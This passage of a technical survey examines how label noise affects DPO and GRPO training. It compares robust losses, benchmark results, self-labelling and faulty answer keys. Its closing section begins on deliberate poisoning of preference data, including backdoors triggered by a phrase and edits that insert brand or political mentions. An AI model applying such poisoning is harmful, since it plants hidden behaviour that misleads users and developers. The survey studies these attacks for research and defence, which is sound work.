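Liang and colleagues measured each part separately, using Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. Changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it further to 88.1%. Adding the new responses lowered it slightly, to 87.7%, although this step had helped when there were no added flips. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but at this flip rate changing the loss raised the win rate more.

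### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustified DPO, leaves the loss on each pair alone and changes how training averages over pairs:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log( mean of exp(−L(m)/β′) )

A pair with a high loss contributes little to the mean, so it has little influence. With a large β′, the expression approaches the standard DPO loss. At β′ = 1 it becomes −log of the mean of σ(m), which has the same minimizer as the sigmoid loss, so reweighting pairs and bounding the loss are closely related.

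*Learning Where It Matters* introduces Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which gives less weight to fragile pairs. For each batch, the method shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, and measures a pair's fragility by how far its own margin falls. GAPO has no noise model and never reverses a label. It depends on wrong labels being more fragile than right ones, and the paper's diagnostics support this for both kinds of flip tested.

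The most developed reweighting scheme dates from October 2026. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, take the likelihood loss and give every pair its own reliability w:

RW-DPO loss = −log[ w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m) ] + penalty(w)

Standard DPO gives every pair a weight of w = 1, and the likelihood loss gives every pair w = 1 − ε. At w = ½ the pair has no effect, and below ½ it trains the model toward the opposite preference. A penalty on low weights keeps the estimates meaningful, because without it training could discount any label that conflicts with the model. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and grows as w falls, but it is bounded, so a label that the model contradicts strongly enough can drop to w = 0 and be fully reversed. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model.

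Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably anyone can detect a flipped label. If a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, even someone who knows the pair's true margin d will guess wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flip in n pairs takes margins of about log n, or 9.9 for 20,000 pairs. Few real comparisons have margins that large, so any method for finding wrong labels one by one will miss some and flag some correct ones.

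### Estimating which labels are wrong

If the flip rate is ε, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular label is right:

P(right) = (1 − ε) σ(m) / [ (1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m) ]

At ε = 0.2, the estimated probability that a label is correct is 99% when the model agrees with it by a margin of 3 and 17% when the model disagrees by the same margin. *RE-PO* (2026) uses expectation–maximization, alternating between estimating such probabilities and training on pairs reweighted by them. It also works with several preference losses other than DPO's. It is guaranteed to recover each annotator's reliability only if the model is perfectly calibrated and each update uses all the data.

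Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, uses the likelihood loss with a separate flip probability ε for each pair. A small logistic regression predicts ε from the two responses' lengths, perplexities and implicit rewards. When the predicted ε exceeds one half, the pair trains the language model to prefer the response labeled worse. Training alternates between the language model and the flip predictor, after a warm-up that trains the predictor on the language model's early preferences, which are mostly correct. With 20% of labels flipped on HH_Golden, ranking accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

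*PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction) adds a third possibility, that neither response is better. It standardizes each pair's margin against a running mean and standard deviation, converts the result into weights for "clean", "flipped" and "tie", and trains on

q_clean L(m) + q_flip L(−m) + q_tie log(1 + e^|m|)

The last term is smallest at m = 0, so ties pull the margin towards zero. The method uses the standard loss for the first 7% of training, then blends in the correction in proportion to its confidence.

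The paper calls this method "online" because it recalculates the weights at every training step. It trains only on stored pairs, with no new responses or labels, so this report calls it fixed-pair training.

Subtracting the running mean can produce evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a standardized value of −1. Luo and colleagues also rescale the margins, but they don't subtract the mean, so that a negative value always means the model disagrees with the label.

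### Benchmark results, and who ran them

New methods usually perform best in the papers that propose them. The table gives one high-noise result from each of five papers. The first row shows a sentiment score and the rest show win rates against different opponents, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Test run by | Model and data | Flips | Own method | Best rival | Standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
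| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, film reviews | 40% random | rDPO 0.99 | SLiC 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Liang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 40% random | ROPO 75.8% | rDPO 52.6% | 49.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40%, chosen by text features | FA-DPO 59.0% | SimPO 45.0% | 35.4% |
| *PLC-DPO* | Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar-60k | 30% random | PLC-DPO 72.3% | ROPO 69.3% | 50% by definition |
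| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 30% random | RW-DPO 55.1% | PLC-DPO 54.0% | 34.5% |

(SLiC uses a hinge loss in place of the logarithmic one, and SimPO is a variant of DPO with no reference model.)

A paper's choice of noise can favour its own method. Xu and colleagues chose which pairs to flip with a logistic model of text features, the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits. They made the task harder for FA-DPO by giving it only the length features, but their flips still affect whole regions of the data, where a method that assumes one global flip rate is unlikely to work well. On the smaller Pythia-1B, the results also depended on the measure. With 40% of pairs flipped on UltraFeedback, standard DPO's ranking accuracy dropped from 68% to 52%, but its win rate only fell from 67.0% to 64.4%, compared with 69.8% for FA-DPO.

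A method's advantage often disappears when other researchers test it. Wrong labels barely reduced ROPO's performance in the experiments that introduced it, but when Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, ROPO's win rate was 36.4%, about the same as standard DPO's.

*PLC-DPO* has the broadest comparison, with 57 test settings. Each setting combines one of four training datasets, one of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of seven sets of test prompts, though not every combination appears. The score is the win rate against standard DPO trained on the same data, as judged by a reward model.

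| Method | UltraFeedback (21 settings) | HH-Golden (15) | Nectar-60k (14) | ORPO-mix-40k (7) | All 57 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 | 36.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 42.5 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 36.5 |
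| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 12.7 |

γ-PO gives each pair its own target margin. None of the 57 settings has deliberately flipped labels, so the table measures general quality more than tolerance of noise. PLC-DPO leads on two of the datasets and matches standard DPO on the other two. The "rDPO" row is weak evidence about the unbiased correction because it is unclear which method the row refers to.

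Separate tests in the same paper do add random flips. On Nectar-60k, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same labels rose from 50.0% with no flips to 56.5% at 20% and 72.3% at 30%. ROPO's rose from 25.9% to 56.5% and 69.3% at the same flip rates, and on ORPO-mix-40k it was slightly ahead of PLC-DPO at 20%. RE-PO reached only 55.1% at 30% flips on Nectar-60k. Its own paper reports gains of up to 7% on AlpacaEval 2, so the two papers' results conflict less than the rankings suggest. In another series, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and just 80 test prompts, PLC-DPO scored higher at 20% flips (71.3%) than at 5% (66.9%), most likely by chance.

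Luo and colleagues provide a rerun by another group, which is rare in this literature. They used PLC-DPO's published recipe and evaluation code, and trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs with three seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Scores are win rates against DPO trained on clean labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
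| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO's robustness held up, but the explanation that it comes from correcting flipped pairs did not. Luo and colleagues found that 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction fell on flipped pairs at the three flip rates, exactly what chance would give. RW-DPO placed between 26% and 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet its win rates were almost the same. If correcting pairs at random works as well as correcting the right ones, much of the benefit may come from keeping margins small rather than from repairing labels.

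*PLC-DPO* reports mixed results on how well its method identifies flipped pairs. In one test with 20% random flips, the method gave a flipped pair a higher "flipped" weight than a clean pair 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. In another test, which flipped hard pairs, the figure was 29% when 5% of labels were wrong and 59% when 30% were. The method therefore seems able to find flips in some conditions, but its win rates don't show that it did.

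Luo and colleagues' own method doesn't reliably identify wrong labels either. It flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the clean ones, and it reduced the weight of flagged pairs without reversing their labels. Their consistency theorems don't cover the settings used in these runs.

*Learning Where It Matters*, the paper that introduced GAPO, reports that GAPO had the highest ranking accuracy under both random and length-dependent flips when Pythia-2.8B was trained on Anthropic's data. When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips, GAPO won 27.8% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO. Without flips, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. GAPO's advantage over SimPO was therefore mostly present without the flips, which lowered GAPO's score by slightly more points than SimPO's.

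Smoothing has had the least consistent results. It did worse than standard DPO on the film reviews (0.83 against 0.88) and in the rerun above, but better in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where standard DPO collapsed. A plausible reason is that capping margins helps when a model would otherwise memorize wrong labels, and lowers performance when it wouldn't. Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding any label flips, with ε set to 0.1. Win rate improved over the starting model by 39% with smoothing, 46% with standard DPO and 51% with rDPO.

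### How the corrections fail under systematic bias

All the derivations above assume that an error is equally likely whichever response is better. A preference for long answers breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, where the better response was shorter, this preference cut its share of the labels from 60% to 40%. Suppose a developer audits the data, finds that 28% of labels are wrong, and sets ε to 0.28. The table shows the gaps that a model would learn with each loss from unlimited data, next to those from the example with random flips.

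| Loss | Random flips (true gap 2.20) | Length bias (true gap 0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1.05 | −0.41 |
| Smoothed | 0.59 | −0.18 |
| rDPO or likelihood | 2.20 | −0.98 |
| Sigmoid loss | Grows without limit | Falls without limit |

The losses that best correct random label flips make bias worse, because they amplify the preference shown in the labels, and biased labels favor the wrong response. Label smoothing amplifies that preference the least, so it does the least harm when labels are biased but also helps the least with random flips.

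Methods that compare labels with the model's margin have a different weakness because they depend on the model being mostly right. Once a model has learned to favour longer answers, it contradicts correct labels that favour short ones, and a method such as PLC-DPO would weaken or reverse those labels. This may explain why Dr. DPO did worse than standard DPO under length-dependent flips. Methods that trim suspicious pairs to resist deliberate flips face the same problem.

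Luo and colleagues' theory requires the initial DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. They note that even a minority of flipped labels can prevent this if the flips depend on a feature of the responses. In simulations with such flips, RW-DPO cut the overall estimation error from 0.67 to 0.53, but the angle between the learned and true preferences only fell from 0.59 to 0.57 radians. The method mainly restored the strength of the preferences and left most of the error in their direction uncorrected.

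FA-DPO models label flips as a function of the two responses' average length and the absolute difference between their lengths. Neither feature depends on which response was labelled as preferred. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators err more when lengths differ a lot, but it cannot capture length bias, where labels that favour the longer response are wrong more often than labels that favour the shorter one.

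RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability can reveal one careless annotator among many careful ones, but they cannot reveal a habit that all the annotators share, because it looks like agreement. To distinguish such a habit from a real preference, a developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as a small set of trusted labels.

### Using the corrections on reward models

In the smoothed, unbiased, likelihood and symmetric losses, m can also be the difference between two reward-model scores, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The algebra doesn't change, so all four losses also apply to reward-model RL. On the film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the unbiased correction raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.94 and smoothing raised it to 0.87, although smoothing had hurt DPO on the same task.

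Xu and colleagues derived their loss for reward models first and then for DPO, but they tested only the DPO version. ROPO, GAPO and PLC-DPO are harder to apply to reward models without changes, because they compute the margin from the language model's own probabilities. ROPO also needs that model to generate new responses. None of these corrections changes the reinforcement learning stage itself. Other researchers have designed separate fixes for that stage, including some for GRPO and for models that label their own answers.

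A developer who corrects a reward model should also revisit β. In the example with random flips, the correction raises the reward gap from 1.05 to 2.20. If β stays the same, PPO then moves about twice as far from the reference model on that pair, measured in log-odds. It also moves further toward any response that the reward model still overrates.

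## Experiments with fresh responses and fresh noisy feedback

The corrected losses change how a model learns from a fixed set of labels, whereas fresh-label training keeps adding new labels, which can contradict earlier mistakes or repeat them. Few researchers have run online DPO or PPO with a judge whose error rate they control, so some of the evidence comes from related settings, in which models judge their own responses or learn from problems with a faulty answer key.

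### The online advantage without added noise

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the responses in runs that all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In semi-online DPO, the model that wrote the responses received the newest weights every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The first two columns show accuracy on maths problems. The last two show length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval and results on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, both with GPT-4 as judge.

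| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
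| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 23 on Arena-Hard. Any comparison of the two under noise has to account for the lead online DPO already had. Choosing between online DPO and GRPO made much less difference, as did a short delay in refreshing the responses, but a delay of 100 updates made training on chat prompts too unstable.

Nobody deliberately corrupted the feedback in these runs, but the reward model for the chat prompts still made errors. It favoured long responses, and the online models learned to write them, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. Online training on chat prompts alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. All the results come from one starting model.

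### Three rounds of DPO with flipped labels

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports the most direct test of fresh but noisy labels. Fu and Xue fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 helpful responses from the Anthropic data, then ran three rounds of DPO on 12,000 prompts. The first round used the dataset's own responses and human labels. Before each later round, the current model wrote new responses, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. In every round, Fu and Xue reversed each label with probability ε.

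The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model. The last row is for the paper's own method, which changes the reference model.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Round 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Round 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
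| Round 3, merged reference model | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

With no flipped labels, every round improved the model. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the second round helped and the third undid some or nearly all of the gain. With 70% flipped, most labels favoured the worse response, and each round made the model worse.

The model was more robust to wrong labels after two rounds than after one, but least robust after three. With 30% of labels flipped, it kept 37% of its clean-label improvement over the starting model after one round, 45% after two and 23% after three. With 10% flipped, it kept 83%, 96% and 70%. Fresh noisy labels therefore helped in the second round, and a developer who stopped there would not have seen errors build up.

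With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a two-point drop between rounds is weak evidence of a real decline. Other results support the decline at 10% flips: the third-round model also scored lower with the gold reward model, on prompts from another dataset, and in a length-controlled comparison with GPT-4.1-nano. The fall from 49.2% to 42.8% at 70% flips is too large to dismiss as chance.

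The first round's human labels contained errors even before any were flipped. If a quarter were already wrong, about 40% were wrong after flipping at ε = 0.3. In later rounds, 30% were wrong if the gold reward model is the standard. The third round lowered the win rate even though its labels were probably more accurate than the first round's.

### How errors reach the next round

A wrong label in one round affects the next round through the policy and the reference model. The policy generates the new responses, so if it has learned an undesirable behavior, both responses in a new pair may show it. In that case, no label on that pair can discourage the behavior.

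The reference model passes errors on more directly. Fu and Xue followed the common practice of using each round's final policy as the next round's reference model. In the ideal case, where training reaches its optimum, the first round produces a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r₁/β), where r₁ is the reward implied by that round's labels. The second round then gives

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π_ref · exp( (r₁ + r₂)/β )

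The rewards from the two rounds add up, including any errors in them. The KL penalty doesn't pull the second policy back towards the original model, because it now measures distance from a model already trained on the first round's errors. If training kept the original reference model, the first round's reward, r₁, would drop out of the formula and matter only through the choice of responses.

This addition can help when labels are flipped at random. In the earlier example with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a model that starts from equal odds picks the better response 74% of the time after one round at β = 1. After three rounds of equally noisy labels on the same comparison, it would do so 96% of the time. But with the annotators who favour long answers, the model would pick the better short response 40% of the time after one round and only 23% after three.

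Random flips alone therefore don't explain the decline in Fu and Xue's third round. With a finite dataset, the model also learns chance errors and moves further from its starting point each round, which can reduce quality even with good labels. Fu and Xue's method builds the reference model by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with a learned weight for each. By the third round, this raised the win rate by 6.9 points with no flips, 8.7 points at 10% flips and 5.7 points at 30%. Much of the benefit thus comes from a steadier reference model and isn't specific to wrong labels.

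Later-round models have also learned from more labels. If each prompt yields one pair per round, a model has learned from 12,000 labels after the first round and 36,000 after the third. Under the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule with ε = 0.3, those carry as much information as 1,920 and 5,760 clean labels, respectively. Fu and Xue discarded the old pairs after each round, so the earlier labels could affect later training only through the model's weights. They also did not train a model on 36,000 fixed pairs, so their results do not separate the benefit of fresh responses from that of extra labels.

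### Models that label their own responses

Some developers let the model label its own responses so that they need fewer human labels. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) compared these self-generated labels with external ones. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters, then ran two rounds of DPO on prompts from science, common-sense and arithmetic benchmarks. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the ones labeled best and worst formed a preference pair. The external labels came from a separate reward model, with help from the benchmarks' answer keys.

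| Model | Source of labels | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Outside | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3 | Itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3 | Itself, with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-2 | Outside | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-2 | Itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2 | Itself, with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

With Llama-2, average accuracy on the same benchmarks was 19 points lower with self-labelling than with outside labelling, although both used fresh responses. The gap was much smaller with the stronger Llama-3. Fresh responses therefore do little to help a model that cannot judge them.

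These errors depend on earlier ones, unlike random flips. The model scores a response by log(π/π₀), which is how much training has raised the response's probability since the start. If the first round mistakenly raises the probability of a bad response, that response gets a high score in the second round, and training raises its probability again.

CREAM, short for consistency regularized self-rewarding language model, limits this by comparing two judges. The current model and the previous round's model both rank the five responses. If they order a share C of the pairs the same way, CREAM trains on

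C · L(m) + (1 − C) · L(−m)

CREAM uses the smoothed loss with 1 − C in place of ε, where C is the agreement between successive models, so a preference label gets less weight when the models disagree. For Llama-3, agreement was 39% and then 46% under plain self-labelling, below the 50% expected by chance. With CREAM it was 73% and then 92%.

Two successive models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a ranking is correct. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly overall, even with CREAM. Replacing the previous model with an outside reward model as the second judge improved Llama-2's first-round results on four of the five benchmarks.

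A single model can give conflicting preference labels when its judgments are measured in two ways. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompted Mistral-7B to grade responses and compared the grades with the model's implicit reward from DPO. On new pairs, the two methods disagreed 50%, 50% and 52% of the time over three rounds. At most one method can be right about a pair when they disagree, so a 50% conflict rate limits their average accuracy to 75%. Training the model to make the two methods agree, and using only pairs on which they did, improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 14%.

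A maths experiment shows more directly that errors in a model's own labels cause the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares GRPO runs that used true answers with runs that treated the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. The runs with self-made labels improved at first and then collapsed, after the accuracy of those labels had fallen steadily. Masking the wrong labels stabilized training. This was possible because maths problems have known answers, whereas a developer who lets a chat model label its own responses has no answer key for finding the wrong labels.

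### Noisy correctness rewards

For maths and code, developers often use GRPO with a program that gives correct responses a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. The program scores each response separately, so its rewards are not preference labels, but errors in them affect training in a similar way. A false positive rewards an incorrect response, and a false negative gives a correct response no reward.

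Let FP and FN be the rates of these errors. A correct response then has an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one has an average reward of FP. The difference is

Y = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call Y Youden's index. If both error rates equal ε, Y is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference. When Y is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness. When Y is negative, wrong responses receive higher rewards than correct ones on average, so training favours them.

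After comparing each response with its group's average, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If the model solves a problem with probability s, the average noisy reward is μ = FP + Ys, and a correct response's expected advantage over a wrong one is

Y / √( μ(1 − μ) )

Suppose FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, so Y is 0.7. If the model solves a problem half the time, noise reduces the advantage from 2.00 to 1.41, leaving 70% of the signal. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, the advantage falls from 3.33 to 1.86, leaving 56%.

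In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B. They flipped unit-test verdicts independently for each response, trained for two epochs without a KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Y | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
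|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training improved the model when Y was positive, did almost nothing when Y was zero, and destroyed the model's ability when Y was just below zero. At the same Y, false positives did more harm than false negatives. A possible reason is that, under the formula, the expected advantage on a problem the model solves 13% of the time is 1.55 with false negatives alone but only 0.68 with false positives alone. When a model seldom succeeds, rare but reliable rewards are more useful than frequent rewards that mostly go to failed attempts.

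*Rate or Fate?* takes its title from its theory's main claim, that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy as long as Y is positive. The runs were too short to confirm this, since the noisy ones were still behind when they stopped. The claim also assumes there is no KL penalty. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that with a fixed penalty, noisy training settles at a lower accuracy however long it runs, because the reward signal shrinks while the penalty keeps its full strength. Rad and colleagues also find that training settles at an intermediate point once they add the penalty.

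Correctness rewards can also supply preference pairs, as in the online DPO runs on maths by Lanchantin and colleagues. If one response is correct, the other is wrong, and the program's errors on them are independent, it ranks them correctly with probability (1 − FP)(1 − FN) and in reverse with probability FP × FN. Otherwise the two responses get the same reward, and DPO skips the pair. At FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, only 2.7% of these pairs with different rewards have reversed labels. But the same errors also create meaningless pairs when the program gives different rewards to two correct responses or two wrong ones.

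### Wrong answer keys

The errors in those derivations are independent for each response. If the answer key is wrong for a problem, however, it rejects every correct response and always rewards the same wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the key's wrong answer 30% of the time, FN is 1, FP is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and Y is −0.375. Training on that problem should make the model worse at it.

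Two papers from 2025 nevertheless suggested that such training tolerates a lot of noise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained models on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and the models came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a maths benchmark. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues found that models still learned when up to 40% of rewards were flipped at random. The second result fits the theory, since random flips at 40% leave Y at 0.2, but the first does not.

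In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found a reason for the first result. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand, and 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in another form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list valid answers to every problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong ones, and tested the procedure on random samples. The procedure removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

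Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set of wrong answers than when trained on correct answers. It also scored 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, so much of what it seemed to learn from wrong answers may have been how to format them. When trained on random whole numbers as answers, the model finished less accurate than it started.

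The damage increased steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Testing with a single attempt per problem understated the damage. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

The wrong answers in this dataset came from the same base model, which made them easy to learn. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct answers, and its output became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. It resembles self-labelling, except that the wrong answers stay fixed while the model becomes more likely to produce them.

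Other experiments look more favourable to noisy training. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong. Performance degraded once half the answers were wrong for Qwen on graph problems and for Llama in maths and science. Llama's training reward in maths was nearly the same at every noise level, which suggests it was memorizing the wrong answers. A model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of one trained on clean answers, so the Qwen results conflict less with those of Zhu and Kang than they seem to.

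*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before.

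Memorized test problems are only one explanation for gains from random rewards. GRPO clips large updates, and with random rewards this may make the model favour methods it already uses often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the effect as a change in the variety of the model's output, with no real information coming from the rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards had sharply different effects on OLMo 2 depending on whether the prompt included a maths instruction alongside a string of random tokens. An instruction can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. In all these accounts, the gain comes from what the model could already do, so a higher score after noisy training doesn't show that the method filtered out the noise.

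### Correcting the rewards

If the developer knows both error rates, a simple formula removes the average effect of the noise. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each noisy reward r with

( r − FP ) / ( 1 − FP − FN )

The observed reward r averages 1 − FN for correct responses and FP for wrong ones, and the correction changes these averages to 1 and 0. At FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, it changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.29 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.14. rDPO applies the analogous correction to preference labels.

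They mostly tested the correction with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In synthetic tests on grade-school arithmetic, they flipped rewards at known rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. With a false positive rate of 0.4 and a false negative rate of 0.5, it raised the score from 48.4% to 56.3%.

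The experiments also used real reward models, with error rates estimated from problems with known answers. One of these models, AceMath-7B, rarely rewarded wrong answers but failed to reward 39% of correct ones. With its rewards, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. On coding problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong solutions, Qwen3-0.6B improved only from 9.0% to 10.5%.

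The correction shifts and rescales every reward without identifying which ones are wrong. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average cancels the shift by FP, so if all problems share the same error rates, the correction only divides every advantage by Y. Relative to the KL penalty, this has the same effect as multiplying β by Y. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by lowering β and adjusting the learning rate. The relatively weaker KL penalty may also explain why Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards in one synthetic test, compared with 65.7% with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the settings for the clean run may have been poorly chosen.

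Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so the method also estimates what the standard deviation would be without noise. With both steps, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 76.5% to 79.1% under one reward model. With the correction alone, which in theory changes nothing, it fell 3.7 points to 72.8%, so chance variation between runs may be larger than the reported 2.6-point gain.

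Zhu and Kang object that such corrections assume independent errors and known error rates, while real errors depend on the question. A correction that uses the same error rates for every problem strengthens the signal on all of them, including those where the answer key is wrong and Y is negative. The theory of El Mansouri and colleagues allows different rates for each problem but requires Y to be positive on all of them, and their experiments used one pair of rates for every problem.

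Zhu and Kang tested forward correction, which is related to that formula but not identical, and gave it the true error rates. When half the answers were wrong, neither forward correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO. All five remained 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean answers.

They also tested natural errors on BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Forward correction did not reliably narrow the gap, and it made one model, GPT-OSS-120B, significantly worse.

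## Deliberate poisoning of preference labels

Random errors partly cancel one another, but an attacker can use every wrong label to teach the model the same thing. Researchers call this poisoning. Its most studied form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

### What an attacker can change

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who both writes the prompts and labels the responses, and so can put a trigger in the prompts. Pathmanathan and colleagues test the same attack on DPO, as well as a weaker one in which the attacker can reverse labels but cannot change the prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also limits the attacker to reversing labels.

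Other attackers can change the text. *PoisonBench*, a benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), includes an attacker who edits preferred responses to mention a brand or a politician. An annotator might still prefer the edited response, so methods that look for wrong labels could miss it. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) let the attacker add pairs with any content but leave the existing pairs unchanged.

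The attackers also differ in how much they must know.

| Study | Training method | What the attacker must know | Share of pairs poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
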